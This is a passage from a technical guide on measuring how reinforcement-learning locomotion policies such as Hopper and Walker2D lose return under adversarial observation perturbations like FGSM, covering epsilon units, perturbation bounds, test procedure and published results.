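Normalised units make it harder to compare policies, because the running standard deviations come from each policy's own training. A policy that moved erratically for longer in training has probably recorded a wider spread of velocities, so the same normalised epsilon corresponds to a larger physical error. Attacks that are equal in normalised units are therefore usually unequal in raw units, and vice versa. Publishing the standard deviations with the results would let readers convert between the two.

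The third convention rescales every input to run from 0 to 1. This suits images because pixel values have fixed limits. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* divides Atari pixels by 255. Its main comparison of attacks uses strengths up to 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, and its tests of defences go up to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues used 1/255, or one step, on Atari. Velocities have no fixed limits, so anyone who applies this convention to a locomotion task has to choose a range, and epsilon can't be interpreted without knowing that range.

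### An epsilon of 0.5 against Hopper's limits

Hopper shows how quickly a raw epsilon becomes unphysical. In the documentation of Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium, the torso starts 1.25 metres above the ground, which leaves 0.55 metres before it reaches the 0.7-metre limit in the Farama Foundation's current version. (Gym's page has this limit backwards and ends the episode when the torso rises above 0.7 metres, which would stop every episode at once.)

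With a raw epsilon of 0.5, FGSM makes the starting height look like either 0.75 or 1.75 metres. The lower value is 5 centimetres above the height at which the episode ends.

The effect on the torso angle is more drastic. An epsilon of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, is two and a half times the permitted lean. An upright robot appears to lean by 0.5 radians one way or the other, and a robot leaning by 0.19 radians appears to lean by 0.69 or −0.31. Any raw epsilon above 0.4 puts the attacked reading outside the range in which an episode can continue, whatever the true angle. The episode carries on because the simulator checks the true posture, but the policy has to respond to a lean at which it never had to act during training, so the test mostly measures how the network extrapolates.

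The same 0.5 is a moderate error in other entries. The unattacked Hopper policy that Chen and colleagues tested moves at roughly 2.5 metres per second, so its observed forward speed would be wrong by about a fifth. The error is also more moderate for Walker2D's torso angle, which may reach 1 radian. An upright walker that appears to lean by 0.5 radians still appears to be in a posture it could have met in training.

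At a raw epsilon of 2, an attack can make Hopper's torso appear to be 0.75 metres below the floor and tilted by 115 degrees. Gym adds uniform noise of up to 0.005 to every starting value, and the Farama Foundation lists the same noise scale for version 4 of the task. A raw epsilon of 0.005 therefore changes each value by no more than this starting noise can, but an attacker applies the change at every step and in a chosen direction.

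Zhang and colleagues suggest that an altered observation should be inaccurate but still meaningful, which is a useful standard for judging these sizes. A raw epsilon of 0.5 does not meet it in Hopper.

### Strengths in published tests

Zhang and colleagues state that their bound applies to normalised observations in MuJoCo. They set it to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2D. Their largest value is 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm, which is 30 times the Walker2D value in the same kind of unit. They did not test HalfCheetah, for which later papers on robust training commonly use 0.15. These papers mostly build on the same code, which suggests that this value also applies to normalised observations.

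*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) attacked DDPG policies in Hopper and HalfCheetah with strengths of 0.005 and 0.01. It used the same two strengths for Atari games and ten times those strengths for TORCS, a driving simulator. A footnote gives the range of values as 0 to 1, which suits pixels but is hard to apply to a robot's joint velocities.

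The footnote can be read in ways that imply very different attack strengths. If Xiao and colleagues left the MuJoCo observations in raw units, an epsilon of 0.005 changes the torso height by 5 millimetres. Hopper episodes end if certain state variables exceed 100 in absolute value, so one could conceivably rescale those variables from the range −100 to 100. An epsilon of 0.005 would then change a joint velocity by 1 radian per second. The footnote probably describes only the image-based tasks, but readers cannot convert these strengths with confidence.

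| Source | Task | Epsilon | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hopper | 0.075 | normalised |
| Zhang and colleagues | Walker2D | 0.05 | normalised |
| Later robust-training papers | HalfCheetah | 0.15 | probably normalised |
| Chen and colleagues | all three | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | not stated, probably normalised |
| *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* | Walker2D | 0 to 0.2 | not stated, probably normalised |
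| Xiao and colleagues | Hopper, HalfCheetah | 0.005, 0.01 | unclear |
| ul Abdeen and Jin | all three | 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, with heat maps up to 5 | not stated, probably raw |

The "probably" entries are based on the software each team used. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* attacks the pre-trained policies that Zhang and colleagues released and keeps their experimental set-up. Chen and colleagues build on the official code for the same method. They list two changes, adding a network and removing reward normalisation, neither of which would affect how the code treats observations.

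ul Abdeen and Jin trained their policies with Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library whose PPO receives raw observations unless the user adds a separate normalising wrapper. They do not mention one, so raw units are the more likely reading. In that case their attack at 0.5 already gives Hopper the impossible torso angles described above, and at 5 it rotates the apparent torso by more than three quarters of a full turn.

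If their units are normalised after all, an epsilon of 2 moves every entry by two standard deviations, which is about 27 times the usual strength for Hopper and 40 times the usual strength for Walker2D. The perturbation is large whether or not the units are normalised. Their results can still show how policies behave under gross errors, but they provide little evidence about the subtle attacks that FGSM is known for in image classification.

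Plotting return against epsilon for all of these strengths on one axis would be a mistake, because with the illustrative standard deviations above, a raw 0.5 is 67 times as large as a normalised 0.075 for the torso height but only 3.3 times as large for the joint velocity.

### Bounding each entry or the whole vector

So far epsilon has limited each entry separately, which mathematicians call an $L_\infty$ bound. Nakanishi and colleagues note that most related work uses it. The main alternative is an $L_2$ bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation,

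$$\lVert \eta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \dots + \eta_n^2} \le \rho.$$

Papers sometimes disagree about which bound an attack obeys. Nakanishi and colleagues list the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues under the first kind, while Chen and colleagues list it under the second. The attack takes steps of random length along a gradient scaled to unit length, which fits a Euclidean bound better.

FGSM moves all $n$ entries by epsilon, so the Euclidean length of its perturbation is

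$$\sqrt{n\,\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The usual strengths correspond to perturbations with Euclidean lengths of about 0.25 in Hopper, 0.21 in Walker2D and 0.62 in HalfCheetah. An image policy with 28,224 inputs has a conversion factor of 168, the square root of the number of inputs, so an epsilon of 0.01 gives a length of 1.68. A Euclidean bound that allows large changes to a robot's observations may therefore allow only a tiny change to each pixel of an image.

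The two attacks still differ when their perturbations have the same length. In Hopper, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.25 could use all of it to move one entry by 0.25 instead of 0.075. Whether this hurts the policy more depends on how unevenly the policy's sensitivity is spread across the entries.

For the linear policy $a = 2s_1 - 0.5s_2$, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 shifts the torque by 0.25, using a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.141. The strongest perturbation of that length follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. It raises $s_1$ by 0.137 and lowers $s_2$ by 0.034, which shifts the torque by 0.29. For any linear policy, the Euclidean attack of matched length is at least as strong as FGSM, because the set of perturbations with length up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ contains the FGSM box.

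The conversion also matters for robustness guarantees. Chen and colleagues point to randomised smoothing, a family of defences that can certify a policy's robustness to perturbations up to some Euclidean length $\rho$. The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the policy, not the original. In Hopper, $\rho$ must be at least 0.25 to cover every perturbation with an epsilon of 0.075. A certificate for a length of 0.075 would not cover most FGSM perturbations at that epsilon.

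A Euclidean bound makes little sense in raw units, because it adds squared metres to squared radians per second. The direction of a gradient step also depends on the units. Converting an angular velocity from radians to degrees per second divides the loss's derivative with respect to it by about 57, so the step changes that velocity less relative to the other observation entries. FGSM avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each derivative, but its step size must still change with the units.

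### Perturbing one Hopper entry at a time

Normalising puts the observation entries on a common statistical scale, but it does not make them equally important to the policy. The most direct evidence is the one-entry experiment by Chen and colleagues. The table gives the mean return for each of the 11 entries. Their PPO policy earned 3,547.9 without noise.

| Entry | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
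| Torso height | 3,282.5 | 2,169.2 | 1,501.0 | 1,093.8 |
| Torso angle | 3,580.5 | 3,575.7 | 3,468.9 | 3,583.8 |
| Thigh angle | 3,486.3 | 3,440.7 | 2,918.6 | 2,172.6 |
| Leg angle | 3,497.9 | 3,540.5 | 3,153.6 | 3,098.3 |
| Foot angle | 3,499.9 | 3,294.4 | 2,632.2 | 2,539.1 |
| Forward velocity | 3,490.9 | 3,245.6 | 3,217.5 | 2,399.4 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435.4 | 3,035.1 | 1,967.7 | 994.7 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,475.6 | 3,395.5 | 1,627.0 | 414.6 |
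| Thigh angular velocity | 3,579.6 | 3,484.2 | 3,373.2 | 2,895.7 |
| Leg angular velocity | 3,561.0 | 3,472.8 | 3,342.9 | 2,896.6 |
| Foot angular velocity | 3,580.4 | 2,966.1 | 2,523.7 | 1,744.4 |

A constant error of 0.1 in any single observation entry reduces the policy's return by at most 7.5%, even though 0.1 is larger than the usual Hopper epsilon of 0.075. If FGSM greatly reduces the return at 0.075, it must do so by combining errors in several entries or by changing the errors with the state.

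The ranking of observation entries by sensitivity also changes with the strength, so a ranking measured at one strength is unreliable at another. Torso height is the most sensitive entry up to 0.3. An error in the torso's angular velocity reduces the return by only 4% at 0.2, but by 54% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The policy seems to tolerate this error up to a threshold and then fall.

The most surprising row is easier to explain if the noise is normalised, as the code suggests. If the noise were raw, an upright robot would appear to lean by 0.4 radians, twice the permitted limit. For the return to stay unchanged, the policy would have to be almost insensitive to its measured lean. In normalised units, a shift of 0.4 is at most about 0.08 radians, and the policy can perhaps infer the lean from its other measurements.

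The experiment covers one policy and only positive noise, so its results are tentative. A constant of −0.4 could produce a different ranking, because the policy will probably make different mistakes when the Hopper's observed height is too low than when it is too high. Differences of a few dozen points are probably sampling error, since several perturbed returns exceed the unperturbed one.

### A separate budget for each entry and state

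Chen and colleagues conclude that a fixed epsilon is unsuitable because it allows too much perturbation in sensitive observation entries and too little in others. It also doesn't account for a robot being more fragile when it is about to fall than when it is stable. They further object that researchers usually choose epsilon empirically, without linking it directly to the damage it permits.

Their alternative is to choose the tolerated damage first. The tester names a loss of discounted return, $\beta$, and computes the largest perturbations that should keep the loss below it. Entry $i$ has its own limit in each state,

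$$|\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le r_i(s),$$

and the method makes the average sum of these limits as large as possible, subject to the condition that even the worst attacker within them costs at most $\beta$. The team calls the result a performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set.

The exact problem is intractable, mainly because an attacked robot visits different states from an unattacked one. Chen and colleagues therefore average over the states that the policy visits without an attack and add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for attacks that greatly change the action distribution. They then approximate the damage by a quadratic function of the perturbation. When no limit hits its permitted minimum or maximum, the solution has a simple form:

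$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{c_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i(s)$ is the slope, the rate at which the expected value of the action changes as entry $i$ shifts. The team computes it by passing the critic's action gradient back through the policy, just as an FGSM attack on $Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))$ does. The curvature $c_i(s)$ is large where a shift in the entry strongly affects the policy's actions. Both make the limit smaller. The number $\kappa$ is the same for all states and entries of a policy and grows with the tolerated loss:

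$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\gamma)\beta + \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i g_i^2/c_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i 1/c_i\big]}}.$$

In an invented example, a policy has two observation entries, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 and curvatures of 1 and 4 in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 20, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of 0.59. The limit is then 0.49 for the first entry and 0.07 for the second. A fixed epsilon would set the same limit for both, even though the second is far more sensitive.

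To run a test, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record some episodes without an attack and estimate $\kappa$ from them.
2. At each step of a new episode, compute $r_i(s)$ for every entry of the true observation.
3. Let the attacker choose a false observation within those limits.
4. Pass it to the policy and apply the resulting action to the true state.

Chen and colleagues did not include FGSM among their attacks, but an attacker can adapt it by replacing epsilon with $r_i(s)$ and keeping the sign of each derivative.

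The tests covered all three robots, four training methods and tolerated losses $\beta$ of 5, 10, 20 and 40, which makes 48 combinations. The largest loss from four attacks stayed within $\beta$ in 77% of the combinations and within 1.25 times $\beta$ in 85%. For ordinary PPO with a $\beta$ of 40, the largest loss was 21.0 in Hopper and 34.2 in HalfCheetah, but 105.6 in Walker2D. Unlike a fixed epsilon, $\beta$ specifies a target loss, but the attacks sometimes exceed it by a wide margin.

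The penalty weight $\alpha$ is the weakest part of the method. Chen and colleagues set it separately for each robot and training method, using diagnostics from unattacked episodes, and the results depend heavily on it. For PPO in Hopper with a $\beta$ of 40, the loss was 21.0 at their chosen weight of 0.15 but 234.7 at a weight of 0.015, close to the policy's entire discounted return of about 269.

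A theorem limits how far the loss can exceed $\beta$, but the limit is too loose to help with this choice. It equals

$$\frac{\gamma^2 A_{\max}^2}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute terms, the advantage being the difference between the value of an action and the average value of the policy's actions in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\alpha$ of 0.15, this comes to about 3.3 million times the square of $A_{\max}$.

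A small loss of discounted return can also come with a large loss of undiscounted return, a limitation that the team acknowledges. A robot that earns the same reward at every step and falls at step 300 of 1,000 loses 70% of its undiscounted return, but only about 5% of its discounted return if the discount factor is 0.99. The team measured a similar gap in Walker2D under its strongest attack, which trains a second network to mislead the policy. At a $\beta$ of 20, the PPO policies lost about 22% of their discounted return but 56% of their undiscounted return. $\beta$ is therefore not a suitable tolerance for a tester who cares whether the robot stays up for the whole episode.

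The method also needs an estimate of the advantage. The team trained a separate network for this alongside each policy, so a tester who has only the finished policy must train one first. Errors in this network's gradients will distort the limits. The limits also treat each observation entry independently, so they do not account for a false height being more dangerous when the vertical velocity is wrong in a matching direction.

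Two policies tested with the same $\beta$ face perturbations of different sizes, because the method allows larger perturbations for the policy that tolerates more. The method is designed to produce similar losses, so the difference in robustness appears in the sizes of the limits $r_i(s)$. Even if the budget is perfectly calibrated, a fixed epsilon is still the simpler choice for comparing how much return two policies lose to the same sensor error, provided its units and standard deviations are stated.

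## Running the test and recording returns

Once the tester has chosen a loss and a scale for epsilon, the test is a short program. The version below perturbs normalised observations to increase the loss. For a loss such as $Q$, which the attack should decrease, the perturbation needs the opposite sign.

```
freeze the policy's weights and its normalisation statistics
for each separately trained policy:
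    for each epsilon in 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.15:
        for each attack in FGSM, random signs:
            for each evaluation seed:
                s = reset the environment with this seed
                until the episode ends:
                    z = normalise(s)
                    FGSM:          d = sign(gradient of the loss at z)
                    random signs:  d = +1 or -1 at random for each entry
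                    a = policy(z + epsilon * d)
                    s, reward = step the environment with a
                save the return and the number of steps
```

The runs at epsilon zero give the clean return, which is the baseline for all other runs. They also test the attack code, since both attacks should reproduce the return of the ordinary evaluation script. If they don't, the code is changing something besides the observation.

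### Freezing the statistics

Normalisation software may keep updating its running means and standard deviations during the test. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* has a setting that stops these updates. If the updates continue and the attack is applied before normalisation, the perturbed observations enter the statistics, and the software gradually subtracts part of the attack.

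Updating the observation normaliser during the test usually has a small effect. After two million training steps, 50 full episodes with a constant error in one entry would move that entry's running mean by only about 2.4% of the error. Starting with a new normaliser that has empty statistics does far more harm, because the policy then receives observations on a different scale from those in training and may fail even without an attack.

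The tester should record the simulator's own rewards. The same Stable-Baselines3 class also normalises rewards by default, which is useful in training but means the recorded return can't be read as a distance or a speed. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* warns that, without the Monitor wrapper, it counts rewards and episode lengths after any other wrappers have changed them.

### Choices inside the loop

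Epsilon is in raw observation units if the perturbation is added before normalisation, and in standard deviations if it is added after. Some normalisers also clip extreme values, which limits large perturbations added before normalisation but not those added after. Suppose the torso height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the normaliser clips at 10 standard deviations. A raw epsilon of 2 metres would shift the height by 20 standard deviations, but clipping removes about half of that shift.

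The policy can execute either its mean action or one sampled from its action distribution. Stable-Baselines3's evaluation function uses the mean by default, while Chen and colleagues sample. Sampling adds noise to the return, with or without an attack, so clean and attacked runs must use the same setting. With mean actions, Hopper episodes differ almost entirely because of small random changes to the starting posture. The action used in the attack's loss is a separate choice, and using the mean there can make the gradient vanish.

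Attacking every step is the simplest rule and the easiest to compare. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* lists two alternatives from earlier work: attacking every $N$th step, or attacking only critical states, in which the policy strongly prefers one action. The paper's measure of a critical state compares the values of a finite list of actions, so it cannot be applied directly to continuous torques. A tester who attacks only some steps should report the fraction attacked, since a small drop in return may just mean that few steps were attacked.

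### How many episodes and policies

Stable-Baselines3's evaluation function runs ten episodes by default, which is probably too few to evaluate a policy under attack. Chen and colleagues' PPO policies in Hopper earned a return of 3,471.7 with a spread of 391.7 when unattacked, and 2,489.8 with a spread of 1,287.3 under a strong attack. If the spread under attack came entirely from differences between episodes, the average return over ten episodes would have a standard error of about 407, compared with 182 over 50 episodes.

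Reusing the same evaluation seeds at every epsilon starts each set of episodes from the same postures, which removes one source of noise from the comparison. These seeds should differ from the training seeds.

The tester has to train several policies with different random seeds, because running more episodes of one policy cannot show whether its training run happened to produce a fragile policy. Chen and colleagues trained four policies for each robot and method. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses three per setting, with 20 evaluation episodes per checkpoint. It makes sense to average over the episodes within each policy and then report the spread between policies, because 200 episodes from four policies still come from only four independent training runs.

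### The random-noise control

The control repeats the whole sweep with random signs in place of the gradient's signs. A policy that falls over under any disturbance of size epsilon has a real weakness, but exposing it does not require the gradient.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports both kinds of test on a PPO policy in Hopper at an epsilon of 0.075. The return was 3,081 without an attack, 2,923 with random noise and 1,763 under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which searches for the false observation that most changes the policy's action distribution. Noise reduced the return by 5% and the MAD attack reduced it by 43%, so most of the attack's effect came from the choice of direction for the perturbation.

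ul Abdeen and Jin compared FGSM with two other gradient attacks but not with random noise. At their large epsilons, some of the loss that they measured would probably have occurred with random signs too.

### What to report

Percentage loss is the usual headline figure:

$$\text{loss}(\epsilon) = 100 \times \frac{R(0) - R(\epsilon)}{R(0)},$$

where $R(\epsilon)$ is the mean return at strength epsilon. It should appear beside the returns themselves, because the percentage depends on how the tester averages. If an attack takes one policy from 4,000 to 2,000 and another from 1,000 to 900, the average of the two percentages is 30%, but the loss in the average return is 42%. The percentage can also exceed 100 when the attacked return is negative, as sometimes happens in HalfCheetah.

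A report should give a measure of spread with the mean return, but in Hopper and Walker2D even the two together can mislead. Under a strong attack, Chen and colleagues' PPO policies in Walker2D had a mean return of 921.1 and a spread of 1,333.2. Walker2D returns rarely fall far below zero, so a spread larger than the mean suggests that many episodes ended early while a few lasted much longer. A typical episode may have had a return far from 921. The median, or a plot with one dot per episode, would show this.

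Returns should also be undiscounted, since discounting gives little weight to losses late in an episode. In HalfCheetah, one set of policies that Chen and colleagues had trained to resist attacks lost 6% of its discounted return but 41% of its undiscounted return under the same kind of attack.

### Falling or slowing down

A return is the number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step, so the same drop in return can come from shorter episodes, lower reward per step, or both. The following Hopper figures are invented and exclude the small torque penalty.

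| Invented Hopper run | Steps | Speed | Reward per step | Return | Loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 2.5 m/s | 3.5 | 3,500 | – | 20 m |
| Attack makes it fall | 400 | 2.5 m/s | 3.5 | 1,400 | 60% | 8 m |
| Attack slows it down | 1,000 | 0.4 m/s | 1.4 | 1,400 | 60% | 3.2 m |

One robot hops well for 3.2 seconds and then falls, while the other stays upright but barely moves. An engineer would respond to these two failures differently, but the return alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

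The time limit also affects the percentage loss for the robot that falls, but not for the slow one. With a limit of 2,000 steps, the unattacked robot would earn 7,000. The robot that falls would still earn 1,400, so its loss would rise to 80%. The slow robot would earn 2,800, so its loss would stay at 60%.

To calculate mean reward per step over many episodes, the tester should divide the total reward by the total number of steps. Averaging each episode's reward per step would give a 50-step episode as much weight as a 1,000-step one. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode earns about 1,000 from the bonus for staying upright, so a mean return far below that is a strong sign that the robot is falling.

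This check relies on the environment's default rule for ending episodes. If the tester turns off `terminate_when_unhealthy` in the Farama Foundation's Hopper, the episode continues after a fall. Every episode then lasts 1,000 steps, so its length no longer shows whether the robot fell. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so the tester has to look at how the speed changes during the episode instead.

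### Area under the curve

A sweep produces one return for each epsilon, and the area under that curve condenses them into a single score. Dividing by the area for an unattacked policy gives

$$A = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max} R(0)} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon,$$

which equals 1 if the attack has no effect and 0.8 if the policy loses a fifth of its return on average over the range. ul Abdeen and Jin define a related score, the integral of the stressed return minus the baseline return. They do not divide by the baseline, so a score from HalfCheetah is not comparable with one from Hopper.

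The area under the curve depends on the largest epsilon in the sweep and doesn't show the curve's shape, so the results should include the full curve as well as the score.

### RoAd-RL as a standardised test

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs this kind of test in a fixed format. The user trains a policy with Stable-Baselines3, and the library then passes each observation through an attack, then an optional defence, then the policy. The attack can use the policy's gradients, but the defence receives only the observation and some information about the current step. Because the parts are interchangeable, the same code can test any combination of them.

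The benchmark covers six trained agents, one for each combination of three algorithms and two tasks: LunarLander, which involves landing a spacecraft softly, and Highway, a driving simulation. Each combination of agent, attack and defence runs at epsilons of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed, making 600 episodes per combination. The library can compute the mean and median return, the rate at which episodes terminate, the area under the curve, and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst episodes. The main results table reports only the area under the curve.

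If the library computes the area by joining the results at the tested strengths with straight lines, the uneven spacing of the strengths gives the result at 0.025 a weight of 40% and the clean result only 5%. A policy that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and drops to zero at 0.05 would score 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 for a policy that loses a quarter of its return at every non-zero strength.

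The benchmark's three seeds vary the episodes but not the training, so it cannot distinguish a weakness in the algorithm from one in the particular trained agent. For policies with continuous actions, the library limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each entry. In Hopper, a length of 0.05 spread evenly over 11 entries changes each by only 0.015.

### When the unattacked policy is weak

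The PPO agent on LunarLander scored 1.282 under FGSM, so on average it did better with perturbed observations than with unperturbed ones. The DQN agent, which learns action values instead of a separate policy network, scored 0.793 on the same task.

Mohan and colleagues do not regard the PPO result as robustness. They describe the agent as operating near a random baseline, with a best average over 200 training episodes of 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN. They think small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise, so the score of 1.282 covers both this improvement and the collapse in return at larger epsilons.

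A small clean return also inflates every ratio. One defence, which tries to detect attacks, scored about −2.0 for DQN and −11.7 for PPO. If both agents' returns were similarly bad with this defence, and DQN's clean return was close to its training best, then PPO's clean return was only about 47. On that rough estimate, the 28% improvement under FGSM is about 13 points on a task where the DQN agent reached 273.

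The tester should set a minimum clean return before running any attack, because an attack can't lower the return of a poorly trained policy by much. In Hopper this minimum should be well above the roughly 1,000 that a robot can get by standing still, since a perturbation that makes such a robot hop by accident would raise its return. Weak baselines also make it harder to compare locomotion papers. The unattacked policies in ul Abdeen and Jin's paper had returns of about 2,000 in Walker2D and 2,500 in HalfCheetah, compared with 3,887 and 5,275 for Chen and colleagues' PPO policies.

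### Signs of a broken test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist for testing defended classifiers, and several of its checks also apply to measuring returns. The list is not meant to be applied mechanically.

If the policy's return doesn't fall at any epsilon, the perturbation may not be reaching the policy. The checklist recommends raising epsilon until the attack succeeds completely, and under very large distortions a classifier should do no better than guessing. The equivalent for a robot is the return of a policy that acts at random. RoAd-RL's PPO agent on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, including defences that cut another agent's score on the same task below 0.35. Either the agent chooses the same actions whatever it observes, or the altered observations never reached it. Replacing the observation with zeros and logging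 the actions would show which. In a locomotion test, another likely cause is a vanished gradient, which can be detected by recording the average size of the perturbation.

If FGSM lowers the return no more than random noise does, this suggests that the gradient points in a useless direction, perhaps because the attack's loss function has little to do with the return or the critic is poor. The comparison is informative only at intermediate values of epsilon, because a very large epsilon makes the robot fall either way. A similar return under FGSM and noise also does not prove that the policy is robust, since a stronger attack may still succeed. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports that a PPO policy in Walker2D earned 4,622 without an attack, 4,628 with noise and 4,507 under the MAD attack, but only 336 under the strongest attack.

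If returns rise with epsilon, the cause may be a weak baseline, too few episodes or a sign error that makes the attack help the policy. Reversing the sign of the perturbation is a quick test for a sign error. Small rises can also occur without any error, even with many episodes, because FGSM always takes the full step. A larger epsilon gives the strongest possible attacker more options, but it may make FGSM overshoot a more harmful observation closer to the true one.

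## Measured losses in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D

Published measurements differ on which robot loses the most return under FGSM. When ul Abdeen and Jin attacked PPO policies, HalfCheetah kept more of its return than Hopper or Walker2D. When Xiao and colleagues attacked DDPG policies in HalfCheetah and Hopper, HalfCheetah lost more. The two experiments used different training algorithms, attack losses and units, so both results may be correct, but they rule out a simple ranking of the robots.

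### PPO policies on all three robots

In the PPO study, each policy had three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and ran in version 4 of its task. The attack lowered the log-probability of the chosen action. The returns are averages over several episodes, but ul Abdeen and Jin do not say how many.

Hopper's return fell to near zero at every epsilon from 0.5 upwards. Walker2D's return fell 75%, from about 2,000 to about 500, and stayed there from an epsilon of 1.0 upwards. HalfCheetah's fell 40%, from about 2,500 to about 1,500, at an epsilon of 2.0.

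A Hopper that stands still earns 1 point per step, so a return of 50 means that it fell within about 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds, unless it was moving backwards. A Walker2D that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, so an average of 500 suggests that many episodes ended in a fall. HalfCheetah episodes always run to the time limit, so a return of 1,500 corresponds to an average speed of 1.5 to 2.1 metres per second, depending on how much torque the robot used. The attacked HalfCheetah was therefore still running forwards.

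The Walker2D result is uncertain because ul Abdeen and Jin give two different accounts of it. In a passage about FGSM, they write that the returns of both Hopper and Walker2D fell to near zero at epsilons of 0.5 and above. After discussing two iterative attacks, which take many small steps and did less harm in their tests, they write that Walker2D's return levels off at 500, but they don't specify the attack. If that figure is for the iterative attacks, FGSM removed nearly all of Walker2D's return instead of 75%. The HalfCheetah result comes from the same later passage, so HalfCheetah's loss under FGSM may also be larger than 40%.

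All of these returns are rough. Ul Abdeen and Jin describe Walker2D's clean return of 2,000 as the highest of the three, but they report 2,500 for HalfCheetah and give no clean return for Hopper in their text.

The missing random-noise control matters most for Hopper. At a raw epsilon of 0.5, random signs would produce the same impossible torso angles as FGSM and might have knocked the robot over just as quickly. If so, the collapse is poor evidence of how effective FGSM is.

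The modest clean returns matter most for HalfCheetah, because a weak policy can look robust, as one did in the LunarLander tests by Mohan and colleagues. A HalfCheetah return of 2,500 is far better than the roughly −200 that a robot would get from uniformly random torques if it didn't move forward, since those torques incur a penalty of about 0.2 points per step. But 2,500 is less than half of what Chen and colleagues' PPO policies scored, and a better policy may be easier to disturb.

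### Walker2D at smaller strengths

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* attacks PPO policies in Walker2D with much smaller perturbations. It tests epsilons from 0 to 0.2, probably in normalised units, with 50 episodes per setting and a random-noise control. Its FGSM attack lowers $V$ at the false observation. The paper presents the returns as curves and concludes that attacks of this kind need an epsilon of at least 0.2 to do serious damage, which is four times the usual strength for Walker2D.

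The policies came from Zhang and colleagues, whose measurements give an idea of the returns at lower attack strengths. They also attacked $V$, but with several gradient steps instead of one. Humanoid, included for contrast, is a three-dimensional walking robot with many more joints.

| Robot | Epsilon (normalised) | No attack | Random noise | Attack on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167.6 | 2,915.2 | 1,799.0 |
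| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4,619.5 | 4,480.0 | 4,589.3 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,270.6 | 5,648.3 | 5,494.7 |

The attack on $V$ reduced Hopper's return by 43%, compared with 8% for noise, so it can do real harm even though its loss function ignores the policy's response. It reduced Walker2D's return by less than 1%. Humanoid's return rose by 4%, well within the spread of 1,074.3 that Zhang and colleagues report for its unattacked episodes.

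Hopper and Walker2D have the same reward formula, and episodes in both end when the robot falls, so neither feature can explain why Hopper lost so much more. Hopper's epsilon was 1.5 times Walker2D's, which may account for part of the gap. Hopper also has one foot instead of two, and it can lean only a fifth as far as Walker2D before an episode ends.

The real-time study also compared FGSM with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single vector that the attacker computes beforehand from one recorded episode and adds unchanged to every observation. FGSM did more damage than any other attack in the comparison in Humanoid, but one of the universal perturbations did more damage than FGSM in Walker2D at epsilon values of 0.12 and above.

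Surprisingly, a fixed error can do more harm than one recomputed for the current state. This may be because the gradient of $V$ changes direction as the robot moves through its stride, so the torque errors that FGSM causes partly cancel out, while a constant error may push the gait the same way for longer. The two attacks also use different methods to find perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate this effect. FGSM does better in Humanoid, possibly because the observation there has several hundred entries over which small changes can add up, compared with 17 in Walker2D.

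### DDPG policies in Hopper and HalfCheetah

Xiao and colleagues used small networks for their DDPG policies. In the 2022 version of their paper, they report returns under white-box FGSM and under three black-box attacks, which do not use the policy's weights.

| Attack | HalfCheetah, 0.005 | HalfCheetah, 0.01 | Hopper, 0.005 | Hopper, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,257.1 | 8,257.1 | 3,061.4 | 3,061.4 |
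| White-box FGSM | 3,447.6 | 980.1 | 1,703.0 | 1,687.2 |
| FGSM computed on a substitute network | 2,149.7 | 1,021.5 | 1,736.8 | 1,694.4 |
| Gradient estimated by querying the policy | 6,173.8 | 1,273.6 | 1,731.2 | 1,711.3 |
| One fixed perturbation from estimated gradients | 8,263.6 | 1,498.4 | 1,843.5 | 1,718.8 |

White-box FGSM cost HalfCheetah 58% of its return at an epsilon of 0.005 and 88% at 0.01. Hopper lost 44% and 45%.

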